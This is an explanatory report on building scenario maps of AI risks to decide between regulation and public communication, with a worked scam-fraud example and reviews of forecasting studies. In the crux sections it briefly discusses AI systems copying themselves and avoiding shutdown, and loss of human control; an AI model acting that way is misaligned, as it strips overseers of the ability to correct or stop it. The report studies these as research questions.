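# Scenario mapping for AI risks: deciding which need policy and which need public communication

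## What is a scenario map, and what is it meant to decide?

A scenario map is a table or diagram that sets out several ways artificial intelligence (AI) could develop, the opposing views on each, and the points on which those views differ. People can use it to decide which risks need a law, a message to the public, or both, and which can be left alone for now.

The demand for scenario maps comes from how widely informed people disagree about where AI will lead. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI researchers disagree about the scenarios, which range from fantastically good to human extinction. He advised governments to invest in seeing the future more clearly and to make sure they avoid the catastrophic cases. That advice is sensible, but it gives legislators no way to tell which of the many possible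 dangers need a statute.

A *scenario* is a description of how AI and its effects could develop, specific enough that people can disagree about how likely and how harmful it is. "Within two years, criminals use AI to write scam messages fitted to each recipient's bank, job and family, and losses to fraud double" is a scenario, while "AI makes crime worse" is too vague to be one. The *optimistic position* on a scenario is the reasoned view that it will go well or prove manageable, and the *pessimistic position* is the reasoned view that it will cause serious harm. Each position applies to a single scenario, so the same person may be optimistic about scams and pessimistic about AI-designed viruses.

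A *policy response* is action by a public authority that binds or pays someone, such as a law, a standard, a licence, a liability rule or a spending programme. *Public communication* means giving people information or arguments to warn, reassure, instruct or persuade them, without binding anyone. The distinction is mostly clear, though a few cases are awkward. A law that makes banks print a warning on every transfer form is a policy response, because the banks have no choice. An advertising campaign is communication even if a ministry pays for it, because nobody who sees it has to do anything.

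### The procedure, with one example

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Record the optimistic and the pessimistic position on each, with the reasons behind them.
3. Find where the two positions differ.
4. Assign a response: policy, public communication, both or neither.

Suppose a consumer-protection ministry is mapping the scam-message scenario. The scenario has already been described, so the ministry next sets out the positions. The optimist argues that a scam message still has to get past an email filter and the payment past a bank's fraud checks, and that the firms behind those defences have AI too. The optimist therefore expects fraud to rise for some months before the defenders catch up. The pessimist replies that filters work best against one text sent to thousands of people, whereas here every message is different. The pessimist adds that one more attempt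 costs the criminal almost nothing, so people who were once not worth the trouble become targets.

The two disagree less than it seems. Both expect the messages to be cheap and plentiful, and both accept that the old advice to look out for bad spelling no longer helps. They disagree about whether filters and bank checks will keep pace. That question is a *crux*, meaning that its answer would move the two sides' estimates closer together or change what they would do. Monthly loss figures, which the ministry can request from the banks, can help answer it. They would not settle a disagreement about how much inconvenience honest customers should put up with.

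The ministry is considering two measures: a campaign telling people to ring back on a number they already have before they send money, and a rule making banks hold any large first payment to a new account for a day. The optimist accepts the campaign, which is cheap and replaces advice that no longer works, but opposes the hold because it would delay honest customers' payments every day to guard against a danger the optimist expects to pass. The pessimist wants both. So the ministry starts the campaign at once and waits for the loss figures before deciding on the hold. If losses are still climbing a year later, the optimist's main reason for opposing the hold no longer applies, so the ministry brings in the rule and records the scenario on the map under "both".

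In this example, the ministry could base much of its choice of response on the pattern of agreement, but it also had to know what each measure costs and whether the people who hear the advice can act on it. The hardest part of the procedure is getting from a pattern of agreement to a response by a rule that someone else could apply and reach the same answer.

### Why sort risks at all?

A government can't legislate against every serious AI risk and warn the public about all of them, because parliaments have limited sitting days and people have limited attention. A bill on scam messages, for example, takes committee time from other bills. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) starts from a similar premise, that nobody can manage AI risks well without ranking them. The ranking depends on how bad each risk is, whom it would hurt most and whose job it is to deal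 with it.

Acting unnecessarily and failing to act can also both do harm. If the ministry imposes the payment hold when the filters would have coped without it, millions of honest customers wait unnecessarily. If it doesn't impose the hold and the filters fail, people lose their savings. A needless public warning may scare people away from a useful service, but if a warning is needed and none is given, people keep checking for spelling errors that scam messages no longer contain.

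Another reason to consider scenarios separately, instead of treating "AI risk" as a single problem, is that a measure that helps in one scenario can do harm in another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI could go badly, points this out, and its leading example is the tension between control and distribution. A rule that confines the most powerful models to a few licensed firms makes them harder for criminals to obtain, but it also leaves those firms with a great deal of power, which people worried about a different scenario want to prevent.

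Brookings (2020), in a report on how governments use scenarios, describes anchoring, the habit of basing every later estimate of a risk on the first one. A first guess that is much too high or too low then distorts policy. A map that records two opposed positions gives readers two first guesses instead of one. Whether that weakens anchoring is an open question, and Brookings warns that people who work with scenarios are subject to the same mental shortcuts as people who work with probabilities.

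### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A scenario describes how an outcome might come about, such as how fraud losses could double by the end of 2028. It doesn't include a probability, although people can attach one. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, as in "There is a 30% chance that fraud losses double by the end of 2028," and after that date anyone can check whether they did.

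Scenarios and forecasts can be used together. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes work on emerging technologies, published two detailed futures for AI by 2035 as starting points for criticism, and said that they were neither predictions nor endorsements. It also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, on separate questions about the milestones in each scenario. A reader can find a scenario useful for planning and still think its milestones are unlikely to be met.

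In a post for Convergence Analysis, a group that researches AI scenarios, Corin Katzke defines a scenario more formally as a combination of *strategic parameters*, each set to a particular value, often accompanied by a narrative. A strategic parameter is a feature of the world, such as the speed of AI progress or the difficulty of making AI systems safe, whose value determines which scenario we are in. Katzke takes the term from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, who adds that disagreements about these parameters underlie different plans of action. This connects the first step of the procedure to the third. If two people want different laws, there is a fair chance that they assume different values for one of the parameters.

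Scenario planning, then, means testing a plan against several such futures instead of betting on one. Katzke's example is the AI company Anthropic, which considered three cases: that AI safety turns out to be easy, middling or very hard. Anthropic then asked what its research would be good for in each. If safety is easy, better training methods help developers to build beneficial systems, and better tests confirm that the systems are safe. If it is very hard, the methods fail, and the tests become the means of convincing everyone else that they have failed. The testing work has a use in every case, which is a good argument for doing it. (Anthropic calls these cases "optimistic", "intermediate" and "pessimistic". There the words describe how kind the world is. On a scenario map they describe what somebody believes about a given scenario.)

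Katzke argues against relying on forecasts alone because neither experts nor forecasters have been reliable about AI. When Grace and colleagues surveyed a large number of experts, the answers were so far apart that only a few could be close to the truth. Changing the wording of a question also shifted the answers, so even the average was a poor guide.

Forecasters have a different difficulty. They usually start with a *base rate*, the frequency with which something has happened in similar cases, but there are no earlier cases of humanity facing AI powerful enough to transform the world. Forecasts on AI questions were correspondingly weak. One analysis of a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic looked at a different set of AI questions and reported a more favorable result, with a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes-or-no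 questions. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.) They too thought AI questions were harder than most.

A later tournament on threats to human survival tested whether experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, would agree if they could learn from each other. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group's final estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

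The track records behind this argument are old. The Metaculus tournament took place in 2019, and forecasters may have become better or worse since AI progress sped up. The point about base rates has held up better because it doesn't depend on forecasters' scores, but it applies to some scenarios much more than to others. Banks have many years of fraud records, so a competent forecaster could learn a lot about the risk of scam messages without a scenario. No comparable records exist for a loss of human control over AI. The case for scenarios is therefore strongest for the risks that are hardest to check, and a map that includes both kinds of risk should show which risks have past cases to count.

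Planners who use scenarios still need some forecasts. An ideal plan would work in every scenario, but Katzke concedes that most plans will work in some and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely. Scenarios do help planners ask forecasters better questions. Instead of asking how dangerous AI is, the ministry can ask whether banks' checks will keep pace with scam messages over the next year.

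In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of methods for thinking about AI's future, Avin (2024) similarly claims that no tool predicts that future reliably. The better tools widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for arguing about which to aim for. Avin also names two hazards relevant to scenario mapping. The first is that disagreement between experts can paralyse an audience, and interested parties can exploit that. The second is that attention tends to go to the extremes of utopia and doom, a pattern Avin calls "the half pipe of doom", borrowing the biologist Drew Endy's phrase. Scam messages fall in the wide range between those extremes.

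### What exists so far

Each part of the procedure has its own literature. For choosing scenarios, mappers can draw on ready-made sets such as the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which gives policymakers five futures to test their policies against, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks catastrophic risks down into chains of causes, so that people can design safeguards for each stage. For recording positions, Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents an online tree of the ways AI could lead to disaster, built by a team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp. Users enter their own probability for each branch, see how much their overall estimate depends on each assumption, and compare their worldview with other people's.

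Noetel reports a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. In it, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for probability, severity, vulnerability and responsibility. Sorting the risks would need such ratings, but they don't show whether a risk calls for a law or a public message. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* examines what proposals such as liability law would change in a detailed scenario.

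No published study seems to take a set of AI scenarios through all four steps, and no paper, forum post or comment thread seems to explicitly propose using the pattern of optimism and pessimism about each scenario to choose between regulation and public messaging.

The nearest thing to a scenario map is *Solving the Right Problem*, a joint project of the Existential Risk Observatory, the research group MIT FutureTech and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. It studies *threat models*, accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Its premise is that people find it harder to coordinate research, policy recommendations and risk communication when their threat models differ or are unexamined. The Observatory's notice *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment, governance*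 gives the order of work: a literature review and a taxonomy, then agreement among researchers on the key cruxes, then policy measures matched to particular threat models. The notice adds that policymakers and the public are even more confused about threat models than researchers are, and that their confusion does real damage.

That covers three of the four steps and part of the last, but the differences matter. The review leaves out risks with no connection to an existential outcome, so it would exclude the scam messages. The project treats communication only as something that muddled threat models make worse, and its plan has no stage for deciding whether a given risk needs a public message more than a law. The project also aims at consensus, while a ministry that has to decide this year needs a procedure that works even if the two sides still disagree after hearing each other out.

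## How are the scenarios chosen?

The consumer-protection ministry already had a scenario to start from. A government that wants to map AI risks in general has to pick a few scenarios out of an enormous number, and a risk left out at this step gets neither a law nor a public message. Most mappers choose some strategic parameters, give each a few possible values, and combine the values into scenarios. Using more parameters leaves less out, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

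### One or two parameters

The simplest sets vary a single parameter. Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023) varies the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the business-as-usual scenario, AI takes over some tasks and displaced workers move to more productive jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. In the other two, AGI arrives within 20 years or within five. Korinek gave each scenario a probability above 10% and advised governments to test their taxes, benefits and financial rules against all three. In the economic model behind the scenarios, wages always rise at first and collapse when AGI is close, so the arrival date largely determines how long a government has to prepare. By October 2024, Korinek's fastest scenario had AGI arriving within three to five years, according to the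 slides for JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024).

Anthropic's three cases also vary one parameter, the difficulty of *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Anthropic warns in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the hardest case may look like the easiest until someone builds a very powerful system. The ministry can wait to decide on a payment rule because a year of fraud figures will show which scenario it is in. If Anthropic is right, nobody can count on similar evidence about alignment.

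The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) groups its scenarios by pace into four classes, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD judged that all four were plausible given the evidence.

Crossing two parameters gives a grid of scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses AI advances with the development of workers' talent to get four scenarios for 2030. In the post for Convergence Analysis, Katzke crosses Korinek's three dates with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty to get nine. This grid shows that the better date for AGI depends on how difficult alignment is. AGI in 20 years may look safer than AGI in five because there is more time to prepare, but if alignment is easy, people might reasonably want the benefits sooner.

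Katzke puts the limit for reasoning through every combination at about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they asked whether European Union competition law would remain enforceable as AI developed. They had four parameters with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations, so they mostly assessed the law against each parameter separately. This is manageable, but it gives up the grid's main advantage, which is showing how the parameters act together.

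### When the combinations run into millions

*Morphological analysis* lists every combination of parameter values and removes the inconsistent ones. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies a version of this method to 14 parameters, including how capable AI becomes, how suddenly it improves, who builds it and how strong international governance is. The paper reports 47 values and 15,116,544 combinations.

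Their own table lists 46 values. Four parameters have four values each and ten have three, so the count is 4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46. The number of combinations is nevertheless correct:

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544

Someone who spent one minute on each combination, without sleeping, would need almost 29 years.

The usual shortcut is to check pairs of values. For example, the study includes a slow transition, in which powerful AI takes decades or longer to develop. That fits badly with another value, human-level AI in under 20 years. Ruling out this pair removes every combination that contains both values, which is 1,259,712 combinations, or one in twelve of the total. The 46 values make only 981 pairs across different parameters, so a small team could check them all in a few days.

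A case with three parameters is small enough to work by hand. The parameters and rules below come from the Centre for Future Generations, which used them in a larger analysis. Each parameter is a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Does anyone know a method that reliably keeps very advanced AI to its developers' goals?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage in AI?

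Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations. The Centre ruled out a US–China race without automated research because it thought governments would not make AI such a high security priority without the rapid gains from automated research. It also dropped cases with neither automated research nor a solution to alignment, because it expected AI there to be too weak for misalignment to be a central worry.

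| Automated research | Alignment solved | US–China race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Out: alignment matters less here |
| No | No | Yes | Out under both rules |
| No | Yes | No | Kept |
| No | Yes | Yes | Out: no race without automated research |
| Yes | No | No | Kept |
| Yes | No | Yes | Kept |
| Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |

Five combinations remain. The Centre excluded the top row because it considered it unimportant for decisions about alignment, though not impossible. This is a strange exclusion, since the row roughly describes the world in early 2025. A mapper could avoid this by keeping one slow-progress scenario and leaving the alignment question blank.

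Five combinations are still a lot for a busy reader, so similar ones are grouped together. The slow case stands on its own. The other four, all with automated research, could be split into two groups by whether there is a US–China race or by whether alignment is solved. Either way, the two combinations in each group differ on exactly one answer. Counting differences therefore can't settle which grouping to use, and a person has to decide which difference matters more. A defence ministry would probably group them by race, while a regulator worried about losing control of AI would probably group them by alignment.

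Kilian and colleagues asked people to rate each value separately, and received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and 42 on impact. They then paired the values, averaged the two ratings in each pair, and ran *k-means*, a standard algorithm for sorting data into groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm starts with one central point for each. It assigns each item to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

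The result was four futures. In "Balancing Act", progress is slow and countries turn inward. In "Accelerating Change", several blocs compete while the technology advances faster than institutions can adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", advanced abilities arise from many AI agents interacting. In "Emergence", AI improves abruptly during an arms race.

The researchers arrived at the four scenarios by clustering pairs of values, not by examining 15 million futures. They reported using 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, but 46 values can make only 981, so some pairs probably appeared twice. Clustering by rating also groups values that people scored alike, even if those values would be hard to reconcile in the same world. "Accelerating Change", for example, combines fierce international competition with fairly good safety standards, and Kilian and colleagues themselves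 call some of its features less intuitive. Katzke objects that the four futures describe clusters of expert opinion, so they predict events only as well as the experts do.

### Two sets built for policymakers

The Centre for Future Generations relied more on discussion. Its team worked between August 2024 and April 2025, starting with 25 candidate parameters that could change a major decision about AI. The team then looked for parameters that were as independent of each other as possible. It dropped "upstream" parameters, which mattered mainly by influencing another parameter, and "downstream" ones, which mostly followed from the others. The nine that remained were all yes-or-no questions, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

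The team then discarded combinations it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It lists two rules in addition to the two in the table above. One excludes worlds with no international treaty where a single developer leads everyone else by at least a year but the leading American firm leads the leading Chinese one by less than a year. The other excludes worlds where anyone can download powerful models but there is no large-scale misuse of them. Applying all four rules leaves 210 of the 512 combinations. The team used its judgement to sort these into about ten storylines and then to revise the storylines with 20 outside experts.

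The experts changed the content of the scenarios as well as the wording. The original arms-race storyline ended in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so the Centre wrote both endings. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each. It presents them using only two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

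The UK's Government Office for Science, known as GO-Science, had less time, because it was preparing for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) describes a mixture of workshops and morphological analysis, with input from more than 70 experts. Staff gathered 27 uncertainties into five broad ones:

- how capable AI is
- who controls it and has access to it
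- how safe it is
- how widely people use it
- how far countries cooperate

GO-Science gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme values, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and checked each pair of values for compatibility. That left 13 combinations, from which experts voted for the final five. GO-Science acknowledged that using only two extremes was unrealistic, so it then added detail by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The scenarios range from "AI Disappoints", with slow progress and investors losing interest, to "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents.

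GO-Science warned that parts of the set might soon be out of date, and it has since produced a new one with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *AI Scenarios 2030* attributes the update to dramatic advances in capability, much greater investment and adoption, and a changed geopolitical landscape. The hope is that departments across government will use the new set as a shared baseline. An omission would then affect all of them, so the choice of scenarios matters more.

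### Causal diagrams

Mappers can also draw the parameters as boxes connected by arrows. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) did this for debates about catastrophic AI risk, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. An arrow from one box to another means that learning about the first should change your estimate of the second, and a scenario is a path through the diagram. For instance, whether advanced AI acts as an agent with its own goals affects whether it is likely to modify itself, which affects how suddenly AI could improve, which affects the chance of a catastrophe.

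Katzke counts 26 main parameters in the model, each containing smaller ones. The designers built the software to let users add probabilities to the boxes. Users can then represent a policy as a change to one box and follow its effects along the arrows. With a list of scenarios, they would have to judge the policy separately in each one. Katzke worries that the diagram has to be right before any of this is useful, and that a simple chain of inferences may not capture a situation so complex and new. Safety engineers have moved away from cause-and-effect models for similar reasons.

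MTAIR's arrows also never form loops, although many real effects do. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other dangerous industries, recommends a looser kind of causal map that can include them. In one of its examples, ineffective regulation may reduce support for new regulation. If the payment hold annoys customers without stopping fraud, the ministry's next proposal will be harder to pass, an effect that five separate stories about the future could easily miss.

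### How the choice can mislead

GO-Science acknowledges that its five scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will probably contain elements of all of them. Adding up the probabilities of overlapping scenarios overstates the risk. Suppose the ministry maps one scenario in which criminals write tailored scam messages and another in which anyone can download powerful AI models. It gives them probabilities of 40% and 30%, with a 20% chance that both happen. The chance of at least one is 40 + 30 − 20 = 50%. Simply adding the two probabilities gives 70%, which double-counts the cases where both happen and makes fraud look more urgent than it is.

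In principle, morphological analysis prevents scenarios from overlapping. Any two combinations of parameter values differ on at least one parameter, so they can't both come true if the values of each parameter exclude one another. Some of Kilian's respondents complained that theirs didn't. Overlap also tends to return when mappers turn combinations into broad stories. A simple precaution is to list each harm once, note every scenario in which it occurs, and choose a response to it only once.

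Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, but may make it feel more believable. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' endings, a research group breaks the safeguards on a downloadable model in December 2027, ransomware then hits retailers and local governments, and a new American president promises to stamp out AI crime. The claim that downloadable models will cause a wave of cybercrime must be at least as probable as that story, because it is true whenever the story is. Judging the story more probable than the claim is called the *conjunction error*. Even if each step in a nine-step story has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole story has a probability of only 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

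The same error can get into the arithmetic. Kilian and colleagues gave human-level AI a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive, fairly rapid transition 0.55, then averaged them to get 0.53 for the pair. If these are probabilities, the chance of both can't exceed 0.51, and it would be about 0.28 if the two were independent. But there is good reason to doubt that they are probabilities, because the ratings for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in more than 40 years add up to 151%. They are better read as scores for how plausible each value seemed on its own, so the four futures have no usable probabilities.

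Scenarios are not forecasts, and the Centre gave no likelihoods for that reason. But a government choosing where to spend its effort needs some idea of likelihood, and if the map doesn't provide one, readers will form their own after reading the stories. It would be better to ask people for the probability of the bare combination before showing them the narrative. One clear benefit of detail is that events can prove it wrong. In the Centre's "Plateau" scenario, for example, AI progress levels off by late 2026. If progress hasn't slowed by then, a mapper can retire or rewrite the storyline.

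Some harms build up slowly, without any event that would make a good scene in a story. Kilian and colleagues give the example of recommendation algorithms that gradually nudge people's choices until, over generations, their preferences have changed. The Centre's nine parameters don't include job losses, which it classed as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, and it deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption.

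GO-Science built its five scenarios from factors that were both important and uncertain. It put more certain trends, such as AI worsening existing harms like disinformation and deception, in the background of all five. That is sensible for exploring uncertainty, since a trend common to every scenario can't distinguish one from another, but it is a poor way to choose entries for a map meant to sort risks. Optimists and pessimists both expect cheap, plentiful scam messages, so this method would leave those messages in the background even though the two sides agree enough to act on them.

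The easiest remedy is to give these background harms separate entries. For harms that develop in stages, mappers can use step-by-step pathways like the one for gradual loss of control in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Failures that spread between AI systems are harder to map. Because most current methods examine one system at a time, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes network models for these failures as future work.

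*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that the International Monetary Fund ran with Korinek's research initiative in December 2025. About 50 people compared two scenarios. Both assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s, and they differed only in the speed of adoption. The resulting note identifies the speed and breadth of adoption as the main source of uncertainty across the scenarios. The exercise was almost bound to produce that finding because capability was fixed beforehand. In Korinek's own scenarios two years earlier, capability had been the open question.

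GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures because it wanted scenarios that would strain policies. None of its five scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. It then concluded that stronger international collaboration would probably be part of any better future. That may well be true, but the set has no highly cooperative scenario to check this against.

Including policies among the parameters causes a further problem. GO-Science excluded new UK government measures from its scenarios so that officials could test their own ideas against the scenarios, whereas the Centre made a binding international treaty one of its nine parameters. If the map will be used to choose a response, GO-Science's rule is better for measures the mapper controls, because nobody can ask whether a scenario needs a law it already contains. Other governments' choices can stay in. As Katzke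 points out, one actor may be able to change what another must treat as fixed. For example, a small country might have to take a treaty between the United States and China as given, while those two governments could decide whether to sign it.

No list of parameters is neutral, and Katzke argues that the right one depends on the question. Mappers can at least publish which parameters they rejected and why, as the Centre did. One rejected parameter was a public backlash in which more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress completely. The Centre left it out because it saw the backlash as an upstream influence on other parameters. Anyone using the map to plan public communication has good reason to add it back and see which scenarios change.

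## How are the opposing positions on each scenario recorded?

Once the ministry has chosen its scenarios, it has to record what optimists and pessimists think about each one. It needs to compare the positions now and check later who was right, so a page of quotations is not enough. Each entry needs five parts: a claim that both sides interpret the same way, the probability and size of harm each side expects, their reasons, the evidence that would change their minds, and the measures they would accept.

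### A model entry

The entry below is for the scam-message scenario and uses imaginary figures. The claim is that by the end of 2028, criminals will use AI to write scam messages tailored to each recipient, and yearly fraud losses will double from $500 million to $1 billion.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this happens | 20% | 60% |
| Extra losses if it does | $500 million, for one year | $500 million a year, for five years |
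| Main reason | Banks and email firms have AI too, and will catch up within months | Filters work badly when every message is different, and another attempt costs almost nothing |
| Evidence that would change their mind | Over the next year, banks stop a smaller share of attempted fraud | Over the next year, banks stop the same share or more |
| Estimate after seeing that evidence | 60% | 25% |
| Measures accepted now | Campaign telling people to ring back | Campaign, and a one-day hold on large first payments |
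| Measures accepted after that evidence | Campaign and hold | Campaign only |

The claim has a date and a threshold, so anyone with the banks' figures can check it. The size of the harm needs its own row because people may disagree more about size than about probability. Here the pessimist's probability is three times the optimist's, but multiplying each probability by the extra losses gives $100 million for the optimist and $1.5 billion for the pessimist, fifteen times as much. The remaining factor of five comes from how long they think the losses will last.

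Each person's current estimate also has to equal the average of their estimates after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose the optimist thinks there is a 20% chance that banks' performance gets worse, and would move to 60% if it did and 10% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, which matches the first row. The pessimist thinks the chance is 70%, and would move to 75% if performance got worse and 25% if it didn't, which averages 60%. The two are 40 percentage points apart today and would be 15 apart after either result, though few real cruxes would narrow a disagreement that much.

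Each side has to answer the question about measures directly, because nobody can infer the answer from the probabilities. In the study described next, one sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues put much more work into recording two positions in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The report describes the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people, mentioned earlier. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and it ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population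 below one million.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 subject experts | 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who know AI |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the participants. The organisers wanted people who disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

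Participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views. The two groups hardly converged, and the debate caused little of the convergence there was. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

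To test whether the two groups disagreed because they didn't understand each other, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned group attributed much the same arguments to them. The sceptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard, progress was fast, and developers had reasons to be careless.

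Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. They based this on a comparison of the lists and didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, though some complained, unprompted, that it hadn't. Still, the result suggests that a scenario map could be improved with little effort if each side drafted the other's reasons and the people who hold the view corrected the draft.

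### How to score a crux

Organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and four that each person answered in about an hour. Nearly all of the questions would have an answer by 2030.

To rank the questions, the study used the *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. Then:

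VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms make proportional changes count, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

The report's example is a forecaster called Alice, who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms:

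- D(0.28, 0.20) = 0.00797
- D(0.157, 0.20) = 0.00267
- VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

That number should be compared with the highest possible score. A question whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen scores 0.217 for someone who puts the chance at 20%. Alice's question scores about 2% of that, which was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes. By the same calculation, the imaginary question about banks scores 21% of the optimist's maximum and 16% of the pessimist's.

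A question can be informative for two people without bringing their views closer, so the study also calculated a *value of discrimination*, which is how much an answer should narrow their disagreement. The best question on this measure was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar project would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

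The pair in the middle of the ranking for this question are "Blake", a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and "Yael", from the concerned group, who put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake would hardly move and Yael would go up to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If it didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19. Averaging the two people's odds gives a yes a probability of about 22%. The expected gap in the report is 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. Weighting the two gaps by hand gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%, probably because the report's percentage uses the logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the best short-term question the study found would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement.

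The groups also had different cruxes, though each group's most informative question was about people like its own members. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group, it was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. Six questions, including whether the United States would require testing of AI systems before release, had no informational value for the median member of either group.

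This doesn't show that evidence is useless, because events before 2030 can reveal only so much about 2100, and sceptics with such low estimates could not expect to revise them much. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

As of late 2026, most of the questions are still unanswered. The METR question would bring the groups together mainly if the answer were no, which can't be known before the end of 2030. The question about superforecasters depends on a survey in 2030. But the answer to one question already seems to be yes. That question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, which people proved with AI in November 2026, is on both the Hilbert and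 Millennium lists. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group had, at 20% against 10%. It was a poor crux, though. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% with such a proof and 0.10% without, and the median concerned participant's was lower with it, at 20% against about 24%. A mapper who picks cruxes by how newsworthy they would be could easily choose this one.

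Mappers should also ask whether a crux is meant as a cause or a sign. Suppose a pessimist says that a new AI law would raise their estimate of catastrophe. They may think the law would do harm, or that a legislature would pass it only after something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believed that most of their participants meant the second, so the answers aren't evidence of whether a law would work.

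### How wording changes the answers

The same study shows how much an entry depends on the exact question. The concerned group's final estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. A separate survey of the same people asked about a broader list of outcomes, which also included the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median probability for at least one of these before 2100 was 35% and the sceptics' was 7.6%, less than a fivefold difference. Over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. A map that recorded only the first question would make many of the sceptics look much less worried than they were.

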